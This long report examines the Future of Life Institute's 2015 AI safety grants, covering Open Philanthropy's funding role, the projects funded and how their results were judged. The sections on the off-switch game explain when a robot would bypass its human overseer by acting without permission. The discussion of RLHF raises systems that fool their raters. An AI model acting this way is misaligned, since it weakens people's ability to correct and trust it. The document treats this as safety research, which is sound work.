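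Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money for the round, although Musk got most of the attention. Malay Mail (2015) mentioned Open Philanthropy's contribution in its report on the awards, but began with Musk turning his worries about AI into an international research programme.

About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. The grant works out to roughly $148,000 for each of the eight, close to the average award. In 2015, GiveWell thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the extra projects without this money. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was less sure, and thought FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other teams' budgets.

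Open Philanthropy also cared about field-building, which means using funding to attract people and prestige to a research area, as well as the results of individual projects. It considered this the first call for proposals explicitly aimed at funding mainstream academic work on AI safety. It thought a talented researcher who wrote a good proposal and received no funding might never try again. The argument is sensible when a field has so few people, but it is hard to test and would justify funding almost any decent proposal.

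In its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy said another major reason it considered the grant was the hope that FLI would involve it more in the process if it was a potential funder. FLI did so, letting Open Philanthropy's staff read every proposal and the panel's written reports, comment on which applicants should advance, and attend the final meeting. The staff also passed on applicants' complaints about the overhead rules, the small budgets and the make-up of the review panel, and asked FLI to change how it communicated with applicants.

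### Dario Amodei's part in the selection

Open Philanthropy influenced the choice of projects most directly through Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. In 2015 he was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu and a part-time adviser to Open Philanthropy, and he joined FLI's review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and 10 did. Of those 10, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either withdrew or lost at the final stage.

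Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. If so, he was responsible for four of the winning projects, more than a tenth of the total, while advising a funder that had not yet committed any money. Open Philanthropy therefore counted these four among the projects it had helped to fund, separately from the eight or so below the cut-off.

It also took their success as a sign that Amodei had been a good influence on the panel. This is weak support, because he was on the panel that judged the proposals. Four of his ten candidates won grants, compared with about half of all the invited teams, though the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. Their success is still some evidence that the proposals were competitive and that the other first-round reviewers might have missed them.

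### Open Philanthropy's reservations

GiveWell's account of the grant was positive overall, and FLI staff reviewed it before publication, so it probably softens the criticisms. The biggest risk GiveWell mentioned was that the research might turn out to be useless, which it thought applied to the whole field at that stage. GiveWell also worried that more attention to AI risk might lead to bad regulation, though it expected grants like this one to make that less likely. It thought some winners would probably have found money elsewhere, despite FLI's efforts to fund only work that others wouldn't.

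Open Philanthropy's complaints about FLI were more specific. FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also helping it decide how much to give. FLI needed to be frank about the weaknesses of competing proposals to give good advice, but it had a reason to make them sound impressive to raise more money. The problem first arose after the initial round, when FLI wanted to know roughly how much Open Philanthropy might contribute. FLI estimated the number of high-quality proposals by polling its reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the applications and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect.

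FLI had given Open Philanthropy the proposals themselves, so it hadn't hidden anything essential, and the estimate may have been an honest one from reviewers with lower standards. But Open Philanthropy felt that FLI had sometimes failed to point out problems, and it could discover this only by redoing much of the review. A donor with less time or expertise would have had to rely on FLI's summary.

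GiveWell also thought that FLI had rushed. More planning, and advice from people who had run similar competitions in AI, might have prevented some of the confusion about which topics were eligible and how the overhead cap worked. GiveWell considered an all-volunteer organisation somewhat risky, although this kept costs low. Open Philanthropy had also made a mistake by not telling FLI how much time it wanted to review the press release about the grant.

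The people involved also knew each other well. Dewey, who had co-written the research priorities, helped run the competition while he was a researcher at FHI, whose director, Bostrom, won the largest award. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Beckstead was a research associate at FHI and a trustee of another organisation that had applied. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director had gone to work for GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Steinhardt, who had gone to San Juan on Open Philanthropy's behalf, won $88,050 for a summer programme.

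GiveWell disclosed most of these relationships itself, but did not mention anyone stepping aside from a decision because of them. So few people worked on AI safety that a reviewer who knew the subject would probably know several of the applicants. GiveWell thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety organisations, but its own ties to the applicants make that judgement less convincing.

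Open Philanthropy mainly regretted how long the process had taken. Karnofsky (2015) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that it could have recommended the grant after a shorter investigation, leaving more time to look for someone to lead its work on biosecurity. Lempel later said that taking part had been worth the money, but he was less confident that it had been worth his time.

Open Philanthropy still made at least four more grants to FLI, totalling $550,000, including one in 2019. It made one of these grants, for $100,000, mainly to help FLI run another call for technical research on AI risk.

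## What research the 37 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute's annual report itemises 32 project grants worth $4,756,023, one policy centre grant of $1,500,000, and four grants for conferences and education worth $448,807. These add up to $6,704,830, but the report's headline figure is $7.1 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The shares below use the itemised awards.

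### How the money divided between fields

In its list of awards, FLI did not sort the projects into the four fields it had planned to fund, so this report classifies them by their titles and by the summaries FLI published for most of them. Another reader could classify some of them differently.

| Field | FLI's expectation | Sorted by method | Machine ethics moved | Two economics projects moved too |
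|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 60% ($4,031,833) | 50% | 44% |
| Policy | 20% | 26% ($1,768,980) | 26% | 26% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 7% ($455,210) | 17% | 23% |
| Education and conferences | 15% | 7% ($448,807) | 7% | 7% |

The share for computer science depends on five borderline projects. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University, Francesca Rossi of Padua and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted to build ethical rules into software. David Parkes of Harvard used economic theory to design rules for groups of AI systems, and Michael Wellman of Michigan studied whether trading programs could destabilise financial markets. All five projects involved computational methods, so they appear as computer science in the "sorted by method" column. But FLI's call for proposals listed machine ethics under law and ethics. If we move the Conitzer, Rossi and Weld projects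 there, the computer science share falls to almost exactly the half that FLI expected. The case for moving the Parkes and Wellman projects is weaker, because the call's economic questions were all about employment.

By any of these counts, FLI spent more on policy than it had planned, and less than half of what it had planned on education. Policy spending was higher because of the grant to Bostrom's centre, since the other three policy projects got only $268,980 in total.

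Even the education share includes grants that only loosely count as education. The largest of the four, $180,000 to Wendell Wallach of Yale, paid for workshops for specialists from different fields. Moshe Vardi of Rice University got $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs. Anna Salamon's Center for Applied Rationality got $111,757, mainly to train 45 promising AI students to notice biases in their own reasoning. Steinhardt's summer programme for exceptionally gifted high school students was to cover AI safety among other careers.

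### Learning what people want

The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Russell's team at Berkeley for work on value learning, and Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for work on the same problem. Both projects started from a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies what earns a reward and the system learns behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. If someone walks to the coffee machine every morning, the system infers that they value coffee.

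The usual algorithms for inferring people's preferences assume that people choose the best available plan for getting what they want, so someone who puts off an essay to watch television would seem not to care about the essay. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning, and his team's publications include "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents". In his summary, Russell raised a related problem for AI systems that reason better than people do. Such a system shouldn't treat humanity's failure to cure cancer as evidence that people don't mind it.

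Long Ouyang got $99,750 to study a similar problem in software that writes programs from a user's examples. Such software can be truthful without being helpful. If a user asks for a word that starts with "a", it might return just "a".

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell proposed a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". His team published it the following year as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper acknowledges several funders, including FLI and the American defence research agency DARPA, and is clearly the work FLI had agreed to pay for.

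The evidence of grant funding is weaker for most of the other papers in this section. They appear on FLI's own list of 43 publications, but that list includes a technical report on self-improving software from 2013, two years before the grants began.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with having a robot watch people and adopt their goals. The robot might end up wanting coffee for itself instead of wanting to make it for its owner. Also, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they won't show the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long.

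The paper therefore treats the human and the robot as partners in a game. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game consists of:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when they take actions aᴴ and aᴿ;
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants;
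- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ;
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards.

Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The robot can get more reward by learning θ, and the human can get more by teaching the robot, so the designer doesn't have to program learning or teaching as separate aims.

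In the paper's example, a manager values a paper clip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two paper clips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignores the robot she makes two staples. The robot infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn, but what the robot makes is worth 4.1 more to her.

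The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.45, and, by symmetry, about 0.55. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would take one of each as proof that θ is exactly 0.5, because it assumes that the user is maximising her immediate reward, an assumption that users have a good reason to break.

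Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that any CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for one decision-maker who can't see everything. If the world has 1,000 possible states and the human has ten possible sets of preferences, the planner has to consider 10,000 combinations. Solving this planning problem is still hard, but much easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with private information.

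In the paper's experiment, a simulated human guided a robot around a grid, and the robot inferred which areas were valuable. Across 500 random sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach worked better than demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. This supports the mathematics, but no real people took part. The optimal strategies also assume that the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which the paper acknowledges is infeasible. The definition also limits the robot to learning preferences that its designers included in Θ.

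### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then used this framework to study shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A system with a fixed goal, such as the car that must reach the airport, has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The researchers asked whether a robot would behave differently if it were trying to serve a person and was unsure what that person wanted. The paper acknowledges FLI, Open Philanthropy and others. By then Pieter Abbeel, one of the four, was also working at OpenAI.

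In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
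|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who judges correctly | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Asking is worth 0.4 more than acting, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot keeps its off switch working because that gets the person more of what they want, so it needs no special rule against disabling the switch.

In general, the robot's incentive to ask is Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0), where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead and E is the robot's expectation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 0.98 and asking is worth 0.99.

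### When the person makes mistakes

The guarantee fails if the person can be wrong. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because its task is clear and the toddler is a very poor judge of driving.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the calculation to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the numerical example, asking is then worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. Acting is still worth 0.2, so the robot should ask if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time.

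More generally, if the robot thinks its action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, it gains by asking only when e is less than 1 − p. It therefore defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it believes itself to be. Safety then depends on how accurate the robot's confidence is.

For example, suppose the person errs 10% of the time and the robot is 95% sure its action is good. It estimates that acting is worth 0.90 and asking is worth 0.85, so it acts. If the action really has only a 60% chance of being good, acting is worth 0.2 and asking would have been worth 0.5, so the robot has bypassed the person when the person could have helped.

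Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model in which people mostly err when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to approve as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to ask when it is uncertain and when the person has good judgement, and less reason when its confidence multiplied by Pr(C) is high.

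Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose a useful action to propose, and the loss grows when it has more options. The result also assumes that the owner is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide.

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the person must also lose nothing by being asked. In the numerical example, if each question took time and attention worth 0.5 to the person, asking would be worth only 0.1, and a robot serving that person would act without asking.

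### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

One of the original game's most important assumptions is that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is unlikely with an advanced AI system. Nobody dropped this assumption until *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell. They found that a robot helping a perfectly rational person may still do best by sometimes acting without permission.

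Their example is a program that deletes files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

If the assistant always asks, the user can't infer from the question which code the assistant has. A user on version 1.0 refuses, since the average result would be −1, and a user on version 2.0 agrees. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The assistant can do better by running old code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so a user on version 1.0 knows to refuse. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

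Garber and colleagues also found that two obvious fixes, giving the person more information or giving the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. In the file example, the assistant bypasses the user for the user's own benefit, but someone who sees only that it acted without permission can't easily tell this from a malfunction.

### Assistance games in 2025

Researchers now call this family of problems assistance games. For years they could solve only tiny ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. But most experiments still used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer.

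Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, developed a Minecraft assistant that helps a player build a house without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the player's next actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search for a good plan.

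A simulated player working alone took 200 actions to finish about 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player took 158 actions and the pair finished about 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. It treated the correction as evidence of what the player wanted, which the off-switch game was meant to encourage.

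Developers usually train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a system's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this rewards a system for fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the system gets no reward for only making a good impression.

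This is an advantage in theory, but Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment did not test it directly. The rival assistant in the human study had learned by imitation, without RLHF, and a Minecraft house is a much clearer goal than most things people want from a chatbot. They proposed applying the method to language models. In 2025, ten years after FLI's grant, they still described assistance games as a poorly studied way to train assistants, while RLHF was part of the dominant method.

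### Noticing when a system is out of its depth

The off-switch game requires a robot to estimate how uncertain it should be. FLI gave $711,049 to four projects on making such estimates, more than it gave to Russell and Evans combined.

Dietterich, who got $200,000, described his subject in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Early AI programs worked in worlds like chess, where the programmer knew everything relevant. From the 1980s, researchers used probabilities to handle known uncertainties, such as whether a pedestrian would cross the road. Dietterich wanted systems to cope with things their designers hadn't thought of.

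He planned to have a system check whether a new situation looked unlike anything in its experience and, if so, ask for human help. It would rule out unsafe actions before looking for the most rewarding one. Recognizing an unfamiliar situation requires the system to watch far more of its surroundings than the task seems to need, because it can't notice a strange event in something it doesn't measure. The resulting papers include work on how much data a program needs to detect rare patterns.

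Percy Liang of Stanford got $255,160 to work on systems whose surroundings change after training. A driving system, for example, can pass its usual tests and still fail badly in a natural disaster. Liang proposed training models to perform acceptably across a range of conditions, and adding checks that switch to a fallback when a model's assumptions fail. The goal of one paper from the project was "100% precision" in interpreting language, meaning a program is right whenever it gives an answer.

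Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago received $134,247 for a more pessimistic approach. His method assumes the worst case among all the possibilities that fit past data, so that a system becomes less confident in unfamiliar situations. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to estimate when a deep network is about to make a mistake. He noted in his proposal that image changes too small for people to see could greatly increase a network's errors.

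Only one project was mainly about security, one of the four headings in the research priorities. Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne got $98,532 to build tools for testing whether an attacker could corrupt a system's training data or evade its judgements.

### Proofs and explanations

Alex Aiken of Stanford got $100,813 for formal verification. His team argued that bugs in AI software are unusually hard to find by testing, because a learning program with a bug may still seem to work, only somewhat worse. They proposed writing programs that update probabilities from evidence, and machine-checked proofs that the programs obey the laws of probability. Such a proof would rule out coding errors in the calculation, but the program could still start from false assumptions about the world.

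André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon got $200,000 to verify systems that combine software with physical movement. A car's computer makes decisions in separate steps while the car moves continuously, and a proof has to cover both. His group contributed to KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about such systems. It also published work towards certificates that let someone else check a proof without having to trust the software that produced it.

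Manuela Veloso, also at Carnegie Mellon, got $200,000 to make robots explain their actions. Her robots already drove around buildings and recorded their sensor readings and actions. She planned to use those records to answer people's questions, and the project produced papers on robots narrating their journeys. An explanation is weaker than a proof, but an ordinary user can act on it. An accurate explanation could also help the person in the off-switch game make better judgments.

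### Human oversight and superintelligence

Paul Christiano of Berkeley got $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". He proposed that an AI system do what a human operator would have done if they had been involved. This was a middle course between having a person approve every decision, which is safe but slow, and letting the system pursue a goal alone, which is fast but risky. He saw that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that some tasks are too complex for the operator to judge without help. FLI's list of publications has no paper under his name.

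MIRI's Benja Fallenstein got $250,000, the main grant for the theory of superintelligent systems. The proposal compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 equation for rocket flight, which ignored most real conditions but gave later engineers a starting point. MIRI planned to develop simplified models of agents that accept correction, and a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. It also wanted to know how a system should keep pursuing a goal if it comes to understand the world in completely different terms. The resulting papers include Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

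FLI also funded a team that thought much of this approach was mistaken. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who got $196,650, argued that proofs about self-improving systems need such unrealistic assumptions that they prove very little. He proposed systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only the changes that experience supports. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge got $36,750 to improve how proof software handles the kind of self-reference that Steunebrink wanted to avoid.

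Funding both approaches was sensible. A small change that passes every test may still be dangerous in a situation the tests didn't cover, and a proof may depend on a false assumption. Nobody in 2015 had a self-improving system on which to compare the two approaches.

Selman received $24,950 to study how quickly AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability, using the mathematics of how hard different problems are to compute. In his summary, he claimed a "general consensus" that progress was accelerating and wrote that people believed human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. But according to the priorities document he had contributed to, researchers disagreed widely about when such systems would arrive.

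### Policy, law and forecasting

Bostrom's $1.5 million grant was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on the long-term effects of AI. Its proposal argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after they were in use. The centre would develop and test policies for governments and companies in advance, because some safety measures might take decades to put in place. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) put the award at £1 million and described the work as both policy and technical research, so the 26% policy share in the table is probably somewhat too high.

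One of the centre's first workshops covered surveillance and international governance. Participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda and held a session with Open Philanthropy on what large funders could do about existential risk. Bostrom also wrote a report on the effects of openness in AI development, which soon mattered to OpenAI.

Heather Roff of the University of Denver got $136,918 to study how weapons that use AI could remain under "meaningful human control". An officer who has one second to approve each target is formally in control, but that control is hardly meaningful because the officer has so little time to judge. FLI's list includes no papers by Roff, and FLI published little else about the project.

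Peter Asaro of the New School in New York got $116,974 to study who should pay when autonomous software causes harm. Its makers may have been unable to predict what it would do, and the software itself can't be held legally responsible. Michael Webb of Stanford got $76,318 to study taxation in an economy where automation has left most people without work. The government would need more tax from those who still have jobs, which may discourage the effort that technological progress depends on. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford got $125,000 to start a code of ethics for AI researchers, using medicine as a model.

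Two projects tried to work out which safety efforts would do the most good. Baum, at the non-profit Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, got $100,000 to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence, and to estimate how likely each step was and how much a given policy would help. Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Centre for Effective Altruism, got $119,670 to build a model comparing safety work on near-term and distant systems. Only today's researchers can work on near-term problems, while later researchers can still help with distant ones. But people are naturally better at solving near-term problems, so they may neglect the distant ones. The model was meant to weigh these considerations, though its results would depend heavily on guesses about when human-level AI would arrive.

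Grace's project, AI Impacts, worked to improve those guesses. It compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and looked for past technologies that had advanced suddenly, to see whether AI might do the same. It later became known for its surveys of AI experts. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that FLI's $49,310 and a smaller grant from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

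## What the grants achieved and how that was judged

By April 2017, when the longest grants were a little over halfway through, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from its 37 projects. That month Open Philanthropy, which had provided about a sixth of the money, published a review of the results. Most of the public evidence on what the grants achieved comes from FLI's counts and that review, and both have serious limits.

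### Papers and workshops

Open Philanthropy used the counts only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across AI safety ideas. This use is fair, but the counts provide little evidence of the grants' counterfactual impact.

Suppose a professor who publishes four papers a year wins an FLI grant and thanks FLI in three of them. FLI's count rises by three whether the grant paid for three extra papers, led her to write three papers on safety instead of something else, or only added a line to the acknowledgements of papers she would have written anyway.

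The Future of Life Institute's list of talks by grantees includes some that probably didn't depend on the grants. FLI announced the winners on 1 July 2015, but the list includes talks that Rossi gave in April and June of that year and one that Wellman gave on 4 June. Wellman's talk had the same title as his project, so he had evidently started on the subject before he had the money. Russell's entry has 19 talks and panels between November 2015 and June 2016, including two at Davos and one at CERN. He co-wrote the standard AI textbook and would probably have received most of those invitations without a grant.

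The workshop figure is even looser, because FLI included workshops that grantees had only taken part in. At least four grantees list the same series of talks at MIRI, so a count of participation could include one event several times.

FLI doesn't seem to have kept the paper count up to date either. In July 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) quoted Krakovna saying that the 2015 grants had supported "over 40 papers". This was fifteen months after the figure of 43 and five weeks before the last grants ended. It's unlikely that the grantees published almost nothing in those fifteen months.

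### Open Philanthropy's review

Dewey, who by 2017 ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without FLI. These 13 projects, about a third of the total, are the review's best evidence that the competition made a difference.

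Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy. It thought some might well have happened anyway, and that it probably wouldn't have funded any of them directly. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, who were somewhat likely to have done similar work without FLI's money. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer programme it ran. Open Philanthropy considered both valuable and had since funded them separately.

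These groups add up to 29 projects, which leaves at least eight with no verdict, and probably more, because a project by an effective altruist on AI strategy could belong to two groups. The review also counts projects rather than dollars. Bostrom's policy centre received as much money as ten average project grants, and if it was one of the six policy and strategy projects, Open Philanthropy was unenthusiastic about more than a fifth of the money.

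Open Philanthropy left most of the projects unnamed to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't compare the verdicts with the research.

The reviewers were also judging their own work. Dewey had helped run the competition, and Lempel, whose impressions make up much of the rest of the review, had dealt with FLI on Open Philanthropy's behalf. FLI staff read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy was still funding FLI, too. In a 2016 write-up of a further $100,000 grant, Open Philanthropy praised the competition for attracting "an unexpectedly high number of strong proposals", although its staff had found fewer very strong ones than FLI had led them to expect. (Both can be true, if FLI's estimate was far above Open Philanthropy's original expectations.)

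Dewey's verdicts may still be right. He knew the projects better than almost anyone, and the review was not especially favourable. But he had relatively low confidence in his judgements because nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated the projects in depth, so they are best read as a well-informed insider's impressions.

Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight or so projects that would have missed the cut-off without its money. Six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is mildly encouraging because the panel had been least keen to fund these projects. However, the evidence came from first-year reports that the grantees wrote themselves and that FLI used to decide whether to renew their grants. Open Philanthropy's review doesn't include similar ratings for the other 29 projects, so we can't tell whether the panel's favourites did better.

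Open Philanthropy thought the competition had made safety research look more legitimate and had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do. But FLI would have held the competition anyway, so Open Philanthropy concluded that its own money had probably added relatively little to those benefits.

### Old research under a new name

Open Philanthropy's main lesson was to be somewhat more worried that applicants might write a proposal that nominally addressed AI safety and then continue with work they would have done anyway. For example, a group that had spent ten years proving theorems about software could add two paragraphs about AI to a proposal for the same work.

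When a researcher relabels a project as safety research, the donor may get no safety research at all. The grants to effective altruists are different, because even if the recipients would have done similar work anyway, FLI still paid for safety research, and whoever would otherwise have funded it could spend the money on something else.

The Future of Life Institute refused from the start to fund repackaged programmes. Its second call for proposals, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), repeats the rule and calls the practice "fishing for money". The rule depends on reviewers being able to recognise such proposals.

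FLI collected much of the information a reviewer would need to judge whether a grant would change an applicant's research. Finalists had to explain how the project fitted into their present research and list all their current and pending funding, which a reviewer could compare with their recent papers. If the proposed work looks like the next paper in a series that another agency already pays for, the grant will probably change very little. FLI also encouraged applicants to state what they would produce each year, which gave its annual reviews something to check. But an annual review is better at catching people who change course than people who relabelled their work when they applied, since those who relabelled it may deliver exactly what they promised.

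A better test would be to follow the finalists that lost. The grants probably mattered if those teams went back to their old subjects, but made little difference if they spent the next three years on the projects they had proposed. Comparing teams just above and just below the cut-off would be fairest, because the panel thought they were of similar quality. There would be too few of these teams for reliable statistics, but someone could read their papers in a few weeks. Open Philanthropy's review contains no such comparison.

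Funders shouldn't reject every researcher whose project continues their earlier work. An expert on verification is the right person to verify AI software, and a funder that accepted only people changing subject would end up with a lot of beginners.

### The claimed influence on public funders

Open Philanthropy suggested two possible cases in which a few million dollars of private money had led government agencies to fund AI safety. If it did, that could matter more than all 37 projects.

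The better-supported one concerns the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) announced that its Robust Intelligence programme would support research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell had argued for including some language similar to FLI's call for proposals. An NSF programme director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter that followed the San Juan conference.

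This chain of events is plausible, but it starts with the open letter, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the grants competition had played any part. The results of the grants couldn't have, because NSF published its announcement on 28 August 2015, four days before the first grants began. Open Philanthropy took the episode mainly as a sign that academics like Russell could influence public agencies more than it had expected.

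The other case is a programme on explainable AI at the American defence research agency DARPA. Open Philanthropy believed it might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but had no specific evidence of causation. The dates are consistent with a link. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and that the research began in 2017. Gunning (2016) presented the plans to prospective applicants in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

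But DARPA had an obvious reason of its own to fund explainable AI. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* begins with the rapid success of machine learning, which was producing useful systems for medicine, finance and defence that couldn't explain their decisions to their users. An agency that buys technology for soldiers would have noticed this problem without FLI's help. I'd give FLI's competition little or no credit for DARPA's program.

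Good evidence of a donor's influence identifies the donor and the size of its contribution. Both are known for a later programme, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call for proposals describes the programme as a partnership between NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of the field's funders, puts its funding at $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

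The grants are similarly hard to separate from other causes of the field's growing respectability. Peter (2016), an investor, recalls in his blog post *The AI Safety Landscape* that in mid-2014 Yudkowsky could complain, somewhat plausibly, that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI. By 2016, Peter found one of MIRI's talks hard to distinguish from a safety talk by someone with mainstream affiliations. He thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had set off much of the change. The book, the conference, the open letter and the grants all came within about a year, and many of the same people were involved in all four.

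### The other $4 million

In December 2017 FLI opened a second competition, only for research on AGI, with some of the money it had held back for the most promising areas. Applicants had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary step towards making it safe.

The Future of Life Institute said it narrowed its focus to AGI because other funders had entered the field since 2015, and many of them concentrated on the short-term problems of existing systems. It did not give the success of its 2015 AGI projects as the reason. The arrival of other funders was probably a better reason than one based on the original plan, since FLI had little reliable evidence about which of its projects had succeeded. The narrower topic also made it harder to relabel ordinary software research, which is easier to describe as "robust AI" than as a necessary step towards safe AGI.

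The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applications requesting $47 million. Ten teams won a total of $2 million. About 6% of applicants succeeded, half the rate of 2015. The average award was $200,000, up from about $149,000 for the project grants in 2015. The two largest grants, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe of Yale for a programme on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI system. Evans, who had won a grant in 2015 for work on learning human preferences, received $225,000 for a new project on amplifying human reasoning. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competing developers keep to a safety agreement.

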